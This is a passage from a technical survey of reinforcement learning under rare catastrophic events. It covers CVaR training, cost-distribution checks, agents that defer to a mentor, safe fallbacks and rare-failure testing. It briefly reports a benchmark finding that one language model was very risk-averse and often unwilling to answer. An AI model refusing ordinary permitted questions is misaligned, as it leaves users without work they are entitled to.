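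An agent may also use up its permitted failures on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) simulates a delivery robot that must reach its target safely at least 60% of the time while using little energy. The standard method averages energy use over all trips, including failed ones, so a failure that uses little energy improves the score. The resulting policy sometimes gives up on the delivery and takes a long, safe route the rest of the time.

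Schmid and colleagues count only the cost of successful trips. They add the running cost to the robot's state so that standard methods can solve the problem. In 1,000 simulations, the average cost of a successful trip fell from 21.8 to 19.7. They accept the usual method when a breach is reversible, such as an office reaching 26 °C instead of 23 °C, but the fuel saved by a crashed plane is irrelevant to an airline.

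### Blindness to success

CVaR is harder to optimise than the average. The standard method runs a batch of N episodes, finds the return q at the edge of the worst fraction α, and estimates the gradient as

(1/(αN)) Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ ≤ q] (Rᵢ − q) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The term 1[Rᵢ ≤ q] is 1 for the worst episodes and 0 for the others, so training at the 5% level uses only 5% of the data. The update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return falls below q.

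Suppose a delivery agent without a gauge takes the bridge half the time, and the program optimises CVaR at the 1% level with batches of 400 trips. It keeps the four worst trips from each batch. A batch has an 82% chance of containing no flood, in which case those four trips all took the long road and returned 10. Then q is also 10, every term is zero, and the agent learns nothing from that batch.

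Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more damaging effect, which they call blindness to success. Because the program keeps only the worst episodes, it may never learn from those in which the agent used a good strategy.

Their example is a maze with a short route and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A guard watches the short route in 20% of episodes and charges a toll that averages 32 points, so the expected toll is 6.4 points. The agent would lose more than that by taking the detour, so the short route is better on average, but the long route is better when only the worst 5% of episodes count.

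The standard method found neither. During training, up to half of the episodes in a batch took the long route, but none of these were among the worst 5%. The agent learned to stay away from both the guard and the target, for a return of −32. Once most episodes end this way, the worst 5% all have the same return and the gradient vanishes, as it does in a batch of trips without floods.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that this trap is hard to escape. If the worst fraction β of returns are all identical, and β is larger than α, the chance of getting out within n training steps is at most

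n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With batches of 400, α = 5% and β = 25%, the chance of escape is below one in ten million even after a million steps. Larger batches make escape less likely, because the worst 5% of a large batch almost certainly lies entirely within the flat part.

### Harsh conditions and a gradually stricter standard

A return can be low because conditions were bad or because the agent acted badly. Greenberg and colleagues want the agent to practise in bad conditions but still learn from its best actions there. Their algorithm, CeSoR, therefore selects the conditions separately from the episodes the agent learns from.

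For the conditions, it uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a proposal distribution to the cases that turned out badly. For the episodes, it uses what they call soft risk. Training starts with the ordinary average and tightens toward the target level α according to

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) m / (0.8M)),

where m is the current training step and M is the total. In the maze, with α = 5% and 250 steps, the agent learns from about the worst 52% of episodes at step 100 and from the worst 5% after step 200. Each step goes as follows:

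1. The program draws a fifth of the episodes from the natural distribution and the rest from the proposal, with importance weights to correct for the difference.
2. It takes the episodes with the lowest returns, at least a fifth of the batch, and refits the proposal to their conditions. In the maze, this changes how often the guard appears and how large the toll is.
3. It updates the policy using the worst fraction α′ of returns.

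Because a fifth of the training conditions are drawn from the natural distribution, the agent continues to encounter ones that have become harmless but could become dangerous again as its policy changes.

In the maze, CeSoR learned to take the long route. With soft risk alone, the agent took the short route because early training rewarded good average results. The sampler alone still didn't let the agent see the long route succeed. To learn the long route, the agent needed to see it succeed and also see the short route go badly.

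The second test, at the 1% level, was a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The driver brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Its agent kept a longer distance from the driver ahead, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the agent trained on the average had. The standard CVaR method did worse than ordinary training, even on CVaR.

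In the third test, the agent rents servers to handle user requests, which occasionally surge. The standard CVaR agent rented eight servers at all times. The agent trained for the average outcome usually rented four and was slow to serve users during surges. CeSoR's agent normally rented five and added more when a surge came. Of these results, this comes closest to an agent adjusting its behavior to the conditions it observes.

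CeSoR requires a designer who can control the conditions and choose a suitable family of distributions for them. Greenberg and colleagues also restrict the importance weights to between 0.2 and 5, a range that would be too narrow for an event as rare as the flood. If the simulator floods half of all crossings, each flood should have a weight of 0.002, but the restriction would raise it to 0.2, which is 100 times too high.

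### Learning from the other episodes

Mead and colleagues warn that a gradual schedule can leave the agent stuck with the policy it learned while maximising average return, if the cautious policy is very different. They instead keep every episode and cap high returns. They prove that maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR if the cap equals VaR_α for the best possible policy.

The bridge example shows why this works. Suppose again that crossing during a flood gives a reward of −500 and there is no gauge. The best policy under CVaR is to take the long road, which earns 10, so the cap is 10. A dry crossing now counts as only 10 and a flooded one still counts as −500, so crossing blind averages 9.49, which is less than the long road earns.

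Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the program estimates it during training. In a harder version of the maze, all six runs with capped returns found the long route. The standard method found it in two of six runs when built on a more modern training algorithm, and the plain standard method never reached the target. In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each round, the plain standard method learned to bet nothing, although a better policy existed even at the 20% level. However, setting the minimum cap on returns too high led agents in the mazes to settle on the short route.

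In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) use the fact that CVaR is an average of quantiles. An agent can learn to improve a quantile from every step of every episode, so they mix quantile updates with the standard ones. On their maze, this method settled on the safe route more consistently than capping did. In a lunar landing task with an unpredictable reward on the right-hand side, it was the only method whose agents almost always landed on the left. They have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start.

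The risks in these tests are frequent. The guard appears in one episode in five, and the lander gets a random reward every time it lands on the right. Events that occur once in 1,000 episodes would be much harder to learn from, since even the worst 1% of blind crossings contains nine dry trips for every flood.

### SteinGate: checking the whole distribution of costs

Much research on safe reinforcement learning limits the average cost per episode. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) object in *SteinGate* that a policy can have rare disasters and still meet such a limit if enough other episodes are safe. With a limit of 25, for example, a policy with zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 2,000 in the hundredth would pass, because its average is 20.

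SteinGate compares the distribution of recent costs with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. It divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. The reference distribution sets the share of episodes that should have zero cost, the share that may exceed the limit, and how the remaining costs should be spread between 0 and 1.

The program then adds up three differences: too few episodes with no cost, too many breaches, and a mismatch in the costs between. It measures the mismatch with the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which needs only the observed costs and the slope of the logarithm of the reference density. So the program doesn't have to fit a curve to a handful of extreme costs. The final score is

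U = (risk under the reference) + λ × (total difference),

where λ sets how strict the check is. If U is within the permitted risk, the next update aims only for reward. Otherwise it aims only to reduce cost. Many earlier methods combine the two aims in one weighted objective, which can let a large reward outweigh the danger.

Chemingui and colleagues tested SteinGate on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table compares it with CPO, which limits the average cost, and EVO, which models extreme costs directly. "Within limit" is the percentage of episodes in the last fifth of training that met the limit, and "return" is the average return in episodes that met the limit.

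| Task | CPO, within limit | CPO, return | EVO, within limit | EVO, return | SteinGate, within limit | SteinGate, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8 | 19.21 | 98.8 | 3.68 | 98.7 | 9.77 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5 | 47.16 | 99.0 | 44.27 | 99.2 | 46.15 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7 | 22.86 | 99.7 | 3.23 | 99.8 | 12.65 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8 | 18.24 | 99.5 | 15.64 | 99.7 | 16.77 |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO and got more reward on every task, nearly three times as much on PointGoal1 and nearly four times as much on CarGoal1. The gap with CPO is harder to interpret because CPO's costs stayed above the limit for long periods, especially on CarGoal1, so it may have failed to enforce even its own limit on average cost.

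The check has two weaknesses for events like the flood. It counts every breach as 1, so it treats a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 26,000. In this respect it resembles a chance constraint more than CVaR. It also relies on small samples. Chemingui and colleagues found that it worked with 8, 16 or 32 episodes per check, but a breach that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would be missing from 97% of 32-episode samples.

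### Is aversion to rare losses justified?

Suppose a flood loses the agent 500 points, there is no gauge, and the operator knows that the flood rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 crossings. An agent that takes the long road gives up about 0.49 points per trip on average. Over 10,000 trips, that adds up to nearly 4,900 points, and crossing blind gives a higher total more than 99% of the time. It isn't obvious why anyone would want the cautious agent.

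One defence of maximising CVaR is that the operator never knows the probability of a flood exactly. Greenberg and colleagues note that maximising CVaR is equivalent to maximising the average return under unfavourable errors in the model, a result they credit to Chow and colleagues. On the bridge, the 1% level allows for floods 100 times as common as the estimate. At that rate, one flood in ten crossings, the average return would be 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 500 = −40.1, which equals the CVaR.

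On this view, caution makes up for poor estimates, so it should decrease as the estimates improve. The long road is better only if floods are about twice as common as the operator believes. The operator might be able to rule that out with a century of river records, but not with three years.

Others think risk aversion can be reasonable even when the probabilities are known with certainty. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) asks whether people value safety for its own sake or as a means to something else. It imagines a cautious client whose adviser secretly stakes the client's retirement savings on an extremely risky bet and wins. The adviser has taken nothing from the client if the client cares only about money, but has still taken something if the client also cares about not having their savings put at risk.

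The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between these. She sees caution as a means to an end, but thinks a rational person, even when sure of the odds, may prefer a guaranteed moderate result to a chance of an excellent one.

Some apparent risk aversion may come from a reward that understates the loss. If a flood would bankrupt the operator, the true loss is larger than 500, because it includes all the deliveries the business would otherwise have made. A designer who can estimate that loss should put it in the reward, and the average will then account for it. CVaR is more useful when the designer can't estimate the loss or its probability well.

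The length of an episode also affects which route CVaR favours. At the 1% level, it favours the long road if each trip is a separate episode. If 10,000 trips make up one episode, it favours blind crossing, because the worst 1% of totals average about 100,100, slightly more than the 100,000 from the long road. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes the same conflict in pensions, where a saver who makes the safe choice every time will very probably retire with less. An agent that defers to its client's caution has to know whether the client cares about the risk in each choice or in the total.

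Language-model agents already have attitudes to risk, whether or not their designers intended them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 preferred the sure option once it reached about 7.6 tokens, below the gamble's average of 10, while GPT-5.6 was as close to maximising the average as the test could measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was at the other extreme, very averse to risk and often unwilling to answer. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens, and these five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or another AI.

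These results come from even bets, so they don't show how the models would treat rare losses, such as a one-in-1,000 flood. But in some scenarios, the description said that a low result would lead to a disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Some models then gave up expected value to stay above the threshold, and rewording the question hardly changed their choices. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models treat staying above the threshold as a rule they must never break, which is closer to worst-case optimisation than to CVaR.

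## Rare events the agent has never met

Extra sampling, replay and cautious objectives work only if the rare event appears somewhere in training. To handle an event it has never met, an agent needs information from outside its own experience.

### Two worlds with the same history

Suppose a dam stands upstream of the delivery route, and the gauge reads high only on the rare days when the dam releases water. On those days, the water covers the bridge in the bridge-flood world and the long road in the road-flood world, while the other stays dry. Either flood would destroy the van and end the deliveries. The two worlds are identical while the gauge reads low.

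After 10,000 trips with low readings, the agent has the same records in both worlds, so when the needle first rises, it takes the bridge with the same probability q in each. It loses the van with probability q in the bridge-flood world and 1 − q in the road-flood world. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the agent has at least an even chance of losing the van. Neither another million trips with low readings nor a better algorithm would change this.

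In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) makes the same argument using a trap, a state from which the agent can never again earn a reward. In one environment, one action is safe and the other leads into the trap, and in a second environment their effects are swapped. Kosoy adds that learning algorithms with the usual guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

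A simulator would let the agent lose the van and try again, but the designer would first have to decide which road floods, and so would have to supply the very information that is missing.

### Beliefs about where the danger lies

AI alignment researchers have studied how much a rough guess about the danger can help. In their model, a learner chooses one of K policies after a practice phase. Catastrophes do no harm during practice, because they happen in a simulator or because a person judges what would have happened. A policy's score is its reward minus C/τ, where C is its chance of catastrophe and τ is a tiny number that sets how much risk is tolerable.

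If the learner practises on situations at their natural frequencies, the number of practice steps scales as

K (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε².

Here b is the largest possible reward, ε is how far the chosen policy may fall short of the best one, and δ is the allowed probability that it falls short by more than that. If τ is one in a million, the squared term is about a trillion.

Now suppose the learner also has a guess, for each policy, about which situations would lead to a catastrophe. The guess can be poor, but it must give every dangerous situation at least 1/a of its true share. The learner draws extra practice situations from the guess, corrects for this with importance weights, and caps the penalty at a(b + ε). The number of steps then scales as

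K (b + a(b + ε))² ln(1/δ) / ε²,

which no longer depends on τ. With b = 1, ε = 0.1 and a = 100, the squared term is about 12,000. The cap doesn't hide any danger, because a policy risky enough to reach it scores too badly for the learner to choose it. A tighter analysis of ordinary practice would probably narrow the gap, but it would still be large.

The result assumes that the learner knows the natural probabilities and that at least one policy never causes a catastrophe. It also depends heavily on the designer's guess. If the designer suspects that a high reading means trouble on one road or the other, the program can practise both cases, provided that the simulator correctly models where the water goes or the human judge knows. But if the designer thinks only of rain and ice, no value of a is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. The agent could then lose the van on the first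 day of high water, despite a perfect record in practice.

A related model has no separate practice phase. At each step, the learner can give up its reward to check how risky its chosen action is. It needs estimates of how often to check, and these must never be too low or, overall, much too high. The number of checks then grows as about T^(5/6) over T steps. Ignoring constants, the learner checks about 10% of a million steps and 1% of a trillion. If the estimate for one kind of danger is too low, the learner can still miss that danger.

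### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent whose designer doesn't have to know what the danger is. The agent has a large collection of models of the world and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across those models. It can also let a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, choose an action.

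Suppose the agent gives each of the two flood worlds a probability of 50%, and β is 0.95. It considers both worlds, and each road leads to disaster in one of them. Disaster is worth zero reward, so the worst case for either road is zero, and the agent always defers to the mentor when that happens. If the mentor takes the long road and the van arrives dry, the agent can rule out the road-flood world. But if it had started with probabilities of 99% and 1%, it would have ignored the less probable world and chosen a road by itself.

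Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, within broad limits on how hard E is to compute. Consider a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If the agent initially gives this model a probability of w, then the chance that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w.

The proof works because, as long as E hasn't happened, the grim model predicts everything as well as the true one does, so no evidence can favour the true model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering the grim model and sees no value in causing E.

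The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of at least 0.99999999. The agent also cannot tell good unprecedented events from bad ones. The first crossing of a newly built bridge is unprecedented, so a very pessimistic agent would tend to leave it to the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring eventually falls to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They don't say how quickly this happens, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple collections of models. The collection must also include a true model of the world. The theorem doesn't cover catastrophes that the mentor causes, such as by driving into the water.

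### How often the agent has to ask

Kosoy gives a rate for an agent that starts with N hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. The agent acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis that remains plausible, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor. An action that meets this condition is safe because the advisor never enters a trap. The advisor must avoid traps and sometimes choose the best action, but it doesn't have to be an expert.

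The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of how far ahead the agent plans, so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about ten times as many. It also grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. One question is enough for the two flood worlds, but a million hypotheses would multiply the bound on delegations by about a billion.

Real situations seldom repeat exactly, and nobody can list every hypothesis. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity instead. It assumes "local generalization", which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

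The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps. Averaging the payoffs would understate the risk, since a van that is 99.9% safe on each trip has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 trips. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, so "avoiding catastrophe" here means doing so almost as reliably as the mentor.

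Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the rate at which an agent asks its mentor for help falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their example divides the possible situations into more and more sections, and the right action in each is unrelated to the right action in the next. It is like a route where new gauges keep appearing, each with an arbitrary meaning.

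The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to come from a family that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent learns which candidate policies agree with the mentor's answers. It asks for help on a small random share of steps, and also whenever it is considering an action the mentor hasn't recommended in a similar situation. As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help go to zero.

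*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that must also earn rewards in an environment with traps. The number of requests for help grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows the resulting share of steps on which the agent asks for help, ignoring constants.

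| Dimensions | 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

An agent that needed 100 numbers to describe its situation would still ask for help most of the time after a trillion steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they expect that an initial set of recorded data would considerably reduce the requests for help. The agent must also measure the similarity between situations perfectly, because it won't ask for help if it mistakes a gauge with a reversed scale for an ordinary one.

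These results also assume that the mentor answers at once. Suppose 1,000 vans each ask for help on one trip in 1,000. If the requests were independent, there would be about one per round of deliveries, and one operator could handle them. But the vans all deal with the same river, so they all see a high reading on the same day. With ten operators and one minute per request, the last van waits 100 minutes. Waymo's cars had this problem during the San Francisco power cut. One answer could serve the whole fleet if somebody notices that every van has the same question.

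### General knowledge in place of experience

A person with a map might work out which road the dam would flood. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, and suggest that language and vision-language models could supply some of the reasoning that driving data can't. They warn that these models sometimes produce made-up information.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, tested whether this knowledge affects what a driving model does. They edited real camera recordings to add a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car in the vehicle's path, half a second to two seconds ahead. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path came from the object. The objects were easy to see, and a standard detector found them in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images.

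Four of the six models build on vision-language models, and the other two (DriveWAM and SimWAM) build on video-generation models. The table shows how much the share of safe plans rose, in percentage points, when the object was visible. It covers 3,228 scenes with an object two seconds ahead.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
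| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage here because they had been trained on a different camera set-up. With their usual set-up, the largest gain was 36 points, for Alpamayo 1.5 and a standing pedestrian. Even then, 62% of its plans led to a collision. Excluding scenes where hard braking couldn't have prevented a collision barely changed the gains.

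The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. Their reasoning mentioned the inserted pedestrians, but the models mostly failed to act on it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of rare driving scenes, states the same problem in its title. With stationary cars, the reasoning itself was often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary only a third of the time.

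Theodoridis and colleagues then briefly trained ReCogDrive further on edited scenes, changing only the part of the model that produces actions. It learned to brake hard, even in fully real scenes and for kinds of objects that weren't in this training, and its ordinary driving barely got worse. So general knowledge may reduce how much experience an agent needs, but it didn't replace that experience here.

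The test scored single four-second plans, and a car that keeps replanning might brake later. But a pedestrian in the road is not an unusual hazard. Knowledge of how things usually work can also mislead an agent. Most people would expect a high gauge beside a bridge to mean that the bridge is flooded, but in the road-flood world, an agent that acted on this sensible guess would drive the van into the water.

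### Stopping, and when stopping is dangerous

If the van can stay at the depot for a return of 0, the agent doesn't need to know which road floods. Suppose the gauge reads high on one trip in 1,000. An agent that keeps the van at the depot whenever this happens averages 0.999 × 11 = 10.989 per trip, about 0.01 less than an agent that knows the safe road. When the event is rare, a safe fallback can make up for almost all of the missing knowledge, although the agent never learns which road was safe.

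In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent with no mentor that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy works in familiar situations and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. Their algorithm always abstains beyond a certain distance from the familiar. Within that distance, it acts until it has enough evidence that acting in that kind of situation does harm. Its average regret per step falls to zero if situations keep coming from the same distribution. No algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very unfamiliar.

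The assumption of gradual change is reasonable if water rises slowly over the deck. The van can cross at slightly higher readings, lose a few points to wet brakes, and stop crossing at that level. But if the deck stays dry until the river bursts its banks, the last safe crossing looks like the others. The assumption then holds only if the allowed rate of change is so large that the guarantee is useless.

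Stopping also has to be safe where the agent is. Halfway across the bridge is a dangerous place for a van to stop, and a drone can't hover forever. Similarly, moving a robot arm back to an earlier position doesn't mend a glass it has broken. *SafeLoop* (2026) moves an arm back in this way when it detects a risk, but counts irreversible changes to objects as hazards or failures.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses general knowledge to choose a better fallback. In its example, a drone needs to avoid a fire engine. A language model might suggest landing in a car park, which seems sensible but would be dangerous if the car park were full of people. Large models can also take several seconds to answer, so the robot consults them in advance. During normal operation, a vision-language model marks possible landing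 places, and a reasoning model lists general dangers such as "near human" or "high temperature". When an alarm goes off, a faster program compares descriptions of nearby places with these dangers and plans a path that avoids the unsafe ones.

In a test on descriptions collected by a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version of the hazard detector caught 82% of the unsafe descriptions and correctly passed 98% of the safe ones. Its average of 90% was slightly better than the 87% from the best of the reasoning models questioned directly. But the result depended on the model used to compare descriptions, and two alternatives averaged 73% and 66%. The method also needs a separate monitor to raise the alarm, so a hazard that the monitor misses never triggers the fallback.

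A fallback can lose many points to false alarms. Suppose stopping on a busy road loses the van 500 points on average, because other drivers may hit it. If the van stops needlessly on 1% of ordinary trips, it loses an average of about 5 points per trip, as much as an agent that always crossed the bridge lost to the original floods.

The cost may also depend on how many agents stop together, as it did when Waymo's cars stalled across San Francisco.

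## Testing an agent against rare events

Suppose the delivery agent has made 3,000 trips without losing the van, and its operator wants to know how often it will fail. A perfect record rules out a high failure probability, but doesn't show that the probability is zero.

### What a clean record is worth

As with floods, a failure with an independent probability p per trip has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in about 3/p trips. Conversely, if n trips pass without a failure, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher p would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. After 3,000 trips without a failure, the upper bound on p is about one failure in 1,000 trips. A single failure in n trips would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and two would raise it to about 6.3/n.

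Short tests therefore establish very little. After practising in World Engine, the car drove about 200 km around Shanghai without needing an intervention, but this supports an upper bound on the rate of only one intervention per 67 km.

Deaths are much rarer than interventions. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Detecting a 5% improvement takes far more driving. The operator might want a standard error of 2%, which requires about 2,500 deaths, or 250 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) reached a similar range, from hundreds of millions of miles to hundreds of billions. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts from this estimate, since no developer can drive that far after every software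 update.

The 3/n bound also assumes independent trips. If 1,000 vans each make one trip a day for three dry days, the operator has 3,000 trips but only three days of weather, so the record provides almost no evidence about floods. And if the developer changes the agent halfway through, the earlier trips are evidence about a different agent.

### Splitting the failure probability

The operator can get much more out of a simulator by testing floods separately:

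P(failure in a flood) = P(flood) × P(failure | flood).

If floods occur on one trip in 1,000, and the agent gets through 3,000 simulated floods without a failure, the upper bound on its chance of failing in a flood is one in 1,000. The upper bound on its chance of meeting a flood and failing on any given trip is then one in a million. Getting the same bound from ordinary trips would take three million trips without such a failure.

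Either factor can be wrong. If the river floods twice as often as the operator believes, the bound doubles. Or suppose one real flood in 100 comes at night, when the gauge is unlit, but the simulator has only daytime floods. If the agent fails in half of the night floods, it fails in 0.5% of all floods, five times the supposed limit. Running more simulations wouldn't reveal the problem.

The 3,000 floods also provide no evidence about the 999 trips in 1,000 without a flood. This isn't a minor gap. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. The full failure probability is a sum over every kind of trip, including the ordinary kind:

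P(failure) = Σ P(event) × P(failure | event).

Bounding more terms requires more evidence. With ten terms and a 95% bound on each, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 50%. To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold, the operator can use a 99.5% bound for each, which is about 5.3/n instead of 3/n.

### Predicting where an agent will fail

Splitting works for hazards on the designer's list. The tester has to search for the rest, and a good agent fails so rarely that random search takes a very long time. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and the finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester would need over 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent had used in training.

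An agent fails much more often early in training, and often in situations similar to those where it fails later. Uesato and colleagues therefore used training records to fit a network that predicts the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting condition x and the stage of training. For the humanoid, x is its initial pose. In their other task, a driving game, x is the shape of the track and a failure is any collision with a wall.

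To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate how often failures occur, it does the following:

1. It draws a starting condition from the natural distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x). Otherwise it draws again, which costs almost nothing because the agent hasn't run yet.
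2. It runs the agent, and records 1/√f(x) if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't.
3. It averages these records over many runs and multiplies the result by the average of √f(x) under the natural distribution. It can calculate that average without running the agent.

This is importance sampling with a proposal q(x) proportional to p(x)√f(x). The square root is there because the tester controls only the starting condition, so the same x may lead to a failure on one run and not on the next. The variance depends on Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x), which this q minimizes. If each starting condition always or never led to a failure, √f would equal f, and the formula would match the ideal proposal for a yes-or-no loss.

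The table gives the number of episodes each task required. For finding a failure, this is the median over five agents. For estimating a probability, it is the number needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true value.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
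| Estimate the failure probability, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure probability, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

After 70 minutes spent training the predictor, finding a failure in the humanoid took about six minutes instead of 77 hours. The predictor also helped Uesato and colleagues choose between 50 versions of the humanoid. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so a tester had no basis for choosing between those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version that was over three times as reliable.

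A simpler method is to rerun the situations in which the agent failed during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but one humanoid had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others.

### One failure is not a failure rate

It took 33 episodes to find one in which a humanoid agent fell, but 15,000 to estimate how often it falls. Estimating takes more episodes because it has to cover every important way of failing, while a search can stop at the first failure.

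Suppose glare on the gauge causes one failure in 100,000 trips, and gauges with reversed scales cause four. The weaker agents ignored gauges, so their records contain no sign that a reversed gauge is especially dangerous. If the predictor rates these trips as nearly safe, a typical test will miss them, as with the dam releases, and give an estimate of about one failure in 100,000 when the true rate is five.

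Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that a predictor trained on weak agents usually overestimates risk, which is the safer mistake. Their humanoid predictor also assigns higher risks to unfamiliar poses. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing and protects against missing a common failure, but not a very rare one.

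Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) generalize the problem in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. Their tester can control random events at every step of an episode, such as a pedestrian's movements and the noise in a car's sensors. This makes chance a second agent whose natural policy is known. The program learns a more dangerous policy to use as the proposal.

To learn the proposal, the program needs a score for how close each episode came to failure. It starts with a lenient threshold, so that a fixed share of episodes counts as failures, and adjusts the proposal to make those episodes more likely. It then raises the threshold until only real failures count. On the bridge, the program might first count water half a metre below the deck as a failure, then gradually raise that level. Uesato and colleagues judged that such methods wouldn't work for their humanoid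 because they recorded only whether it fell, not how close it came to falling. A tester therefore needs either a graded measure of danger or a supply of weaker agents.

A proposal trained in this way can still settle on a single type of failure. Corso and colleagues therefore train several proposals and weight each sample by

w(x) = p(x) / [(1/M) Σ qₘ(x)],

where M is the number of proposals. Dividing by the average prevents a sample from getting a huge weight just because it came from the wrong proposal. Suppose a particular ice failure has a natural probability of 0.0001. A flood proposal produces it with probability 0.000001 and an ice proposal with probability 0.5. If the flood proposal happens to produce it, the usual weight is 100, but the averaged weight is about 0.0004. The estimate remains correct on average, because the samples as a whole come from the mixture.

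Corso and colleagues tested their method on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep upright. An earlier method concentrated on one way of falling, while theirs covered the range of failures and estimated the probability of failure more accurately than random sampling did. But using several proposal distributions helps only if they find different failures, and they aren't guaranteed to find them all.

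As in training, the product of the step weights becomes unstable over long episodes. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* avoids much of this instability by updating its estimate after every step, much as REASA does. In a grid world with moving lava, where the agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes, the paper reports that the estimate settled after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for random testing.

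### Dense reinforcement learning

Traffic is too complex for a tester to choose a dangerous starting position and leave the rest to chance, so Feng and colleagues trained the cars around the vehicle under test. These cars drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The network learns when to do this, which car to use, which manoeuvre to choose and how probable to make it.

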